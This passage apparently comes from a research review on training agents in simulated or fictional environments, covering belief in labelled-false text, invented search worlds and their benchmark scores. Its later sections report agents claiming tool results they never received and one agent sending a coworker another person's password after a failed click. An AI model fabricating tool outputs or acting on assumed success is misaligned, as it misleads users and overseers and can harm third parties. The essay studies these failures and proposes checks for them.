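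Labelling invented content as fictional may not protect the model. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and the models came to believe the claim. In one example, described in the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, models concluded that Ed Sheeran would easily win a 100-metre race against someone who runs it in 12 seconds. The effect persisted when the documents were presented as fiction. When the documents included specific corrections, such as the name of the real Olympic champion, the average belief rate was still 39.9%.

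The kind of label may matter. In a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, the user gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false, but believed the document significantly less when the label attributed it to a known fiction author or quoted an expert who rejected it. All of these experiments concern models that train on the false text. A system prompt that calls a simulated shop fictional would be a weak safeguard if observations count towards the loss, but the label may matter much less if observations are masked.

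### Correct steps with false details

An agent could learn the right sequence of steps from a trajectory whose facts are all invented. A central question in the dispute is therefore whether training depends more on the structure of an example or on its correctness, but there is little direct evidence for agents.

In a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer, cited by Yuan and colleagues, errors in step-by-step solutions to algorithmic problems did more harm when they were consistent with the rest of the solution than when they were isolated. An error that carries through a calculation makes the later steps wrong too, and the model trains on all of them. This may explain why the result differs from the finding that a plausible wrong word does less damage when the following text fits it.

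Suppose the agent reasons that regular members get two free bags and then charges Nina, a regular member, $50 for three. The arithmetic follows from the rule, but the rule is false, so the agent would learn to undercharge every regular member. Inventing Nina's membership level does no such harm if the agent charges her the correct fee for that level.

Lee and colleagues found that the teacher's reasoning mattered more than the simulator's memory, which fits this view. But the teacher was a strong model whose reasoning was probably mostly sound, so the result doesn't show that any reasoning would have worked. A better test would keep the format and length of the reasoning but change one rule in each example.

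### Search worlds with invented answers

The search experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* goes furthest in inventing facts, because its training worlds contain no real answers. To build each world, the team collected real documents, designed a database modelled on their subject matter and had a language model fill it with fictional entries. The team then queried the database to get the correct answers and wrote a question to match each query. One world includes a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029, with real brand names but fictional models. In another example, 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030, and the simulator writes news articles and population records that agree with this.

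The team gives two reasons for inventing the answers. The first, as in *PhantomEnvironments*, is to make the agent search instead of answering from parametric memory. If the questions were about real phones, the agent could earn rewards by answering from memory and learn that searching is optional.

The second reason is that simulating a real search engine could teach the agent plausible falsehoods about real things. A simulated article about an actual phone might get its battery size wrong, and the agent might later repeat the error. The team argues that fully fictional facts can't cause this confusion because they have no real counterpart. It also ran automated searches to check that the invented facts couldn't be found on the web.

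This is a sensible precaution, but "can't" is too strong. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that new facts interfere most with what a model knows about similar things, and a fictional phone from a real brand is very similar to a real one. A ranking for 2029 will also have a real counterpart once 2029 arrives. The agent reads these facts mainly in search results, which RL normally masks, so the interference may be slight. Asking the agent about the same brands before and after training, with no search tool, would test this.

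The agent trained in the fictional worlds scored 50.3% for correct table entries on WideSearch, compared with 45.6% for the one trained with a live search engine. Training in the fictional worlds raised the score for complete rows, a stricter measure, from 13.7% to 24.2%. A much larger agent, with 397 billion parameters, also improved, from 70.1% to 74.0% for entries and from 45.7% to 51.7% for rows.

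The 4.7-point lead over live search doesn't show that fictional facts are better training material than real ones. The team also designed the simulated snippets to withhold details and mixed useful results with background material. The training questions must also have differed, because a live search engine can't answer questions about a fictional world. Both agents learned to cut their searches from about 5 per attempt to 3.5, so their behaviour differed mainly in how many pages they opened. Real search results with shortened snippets might have taught the same habit.

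Like the results from *PhantomEnvironments* and *SearchGym*, this one shows that an agent can learn to search real sources by training in a consistent fictional world. But WideSearch can't measure whether the agents remembered any of the fiction, because they could read the real information during the test.

### Reporting results that no tool returned

Some agents do report results without using a tool. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models on tasks with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. A run counted as fabricated if the agent had received no tool output but still claimed a result, such as a temperature or a completed booking. The rates come from runs in which the test was set to replace one argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong value:

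| Model | Runs with fabricated tool use |
|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% |

The other seven models had rates between 0.5% and 18.0%. These are lower bounds, because the rule that identified fabrications missed about a third of the ones a language-model judge found. The models are also old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

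Much of the problem came from the test harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. The harness ended the task whenever it found a final answer, even if the same response contained a tool call that hadn't run. In 462 of the commercial models' 469 runs where no tool ran, the model had written a call, guessed the result and answered in the same response. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness but in 93.5% with its built-in interface for tool calls.

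This closely resembles one-call trajectory generation, because in both, a model writes an action and then continues as if it had received the result. Both can be remedied by stopping the model after each action and having something else supply the reply. But we can't tell whether simulated training data caused any of the fabrications, because the study tested finished models without comparing how they were trained. Simulated tools don't seem to have caused them. In a separate pilot with four OpenAI models, the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

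Fabricated runs can easily end up in training data. Gemini 2.0 Flash fabricated results in 51% of the ordinary runs that the study could verify, and only 5.6% of those runs were correct. A simple text-matching score passed 63.4% of them because, for example, an invented forecast for Mumbai still mentions Mumbai. A developer who used that score to select trajectories for SFT would keep mostly wrong ones and train the next agent to make up results too.

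Agents also invent success after real actions that failed. In one *MIRAGE-Bench* example, from Zhang and colleagues, an agent tries to switch from one coworker's chat to another's. The click fails and the page still shows the first chat, but the agent assumes it worked and sends the first coworker the other's password.

Language-model judges may not catch these errors in training data. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could find the step where a hallucination began in an agent's trajectory. The best model found the right step 41.1% of the time. For tool-use errors, which include leaving out a necessary call, five leading commercial models averaged 11.6%. The researchers made the benchmark deliberately hard by removing trajectories on which four judges all agreed. Even so, a judge that struggles to detect a missing call will often miss an agent using a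 booking code before it could have known the code.

Simple programs can do better on the clearest cases. Gurram's rule flags a run when the agent makes a claim that depends on tool output but the log contains none. The language-model judge also classified about 96% of the flagged runs as fabrications. Before training, a developer could run the same check on every simulated trajectory and search for codes and names that the agent uses before they appear.
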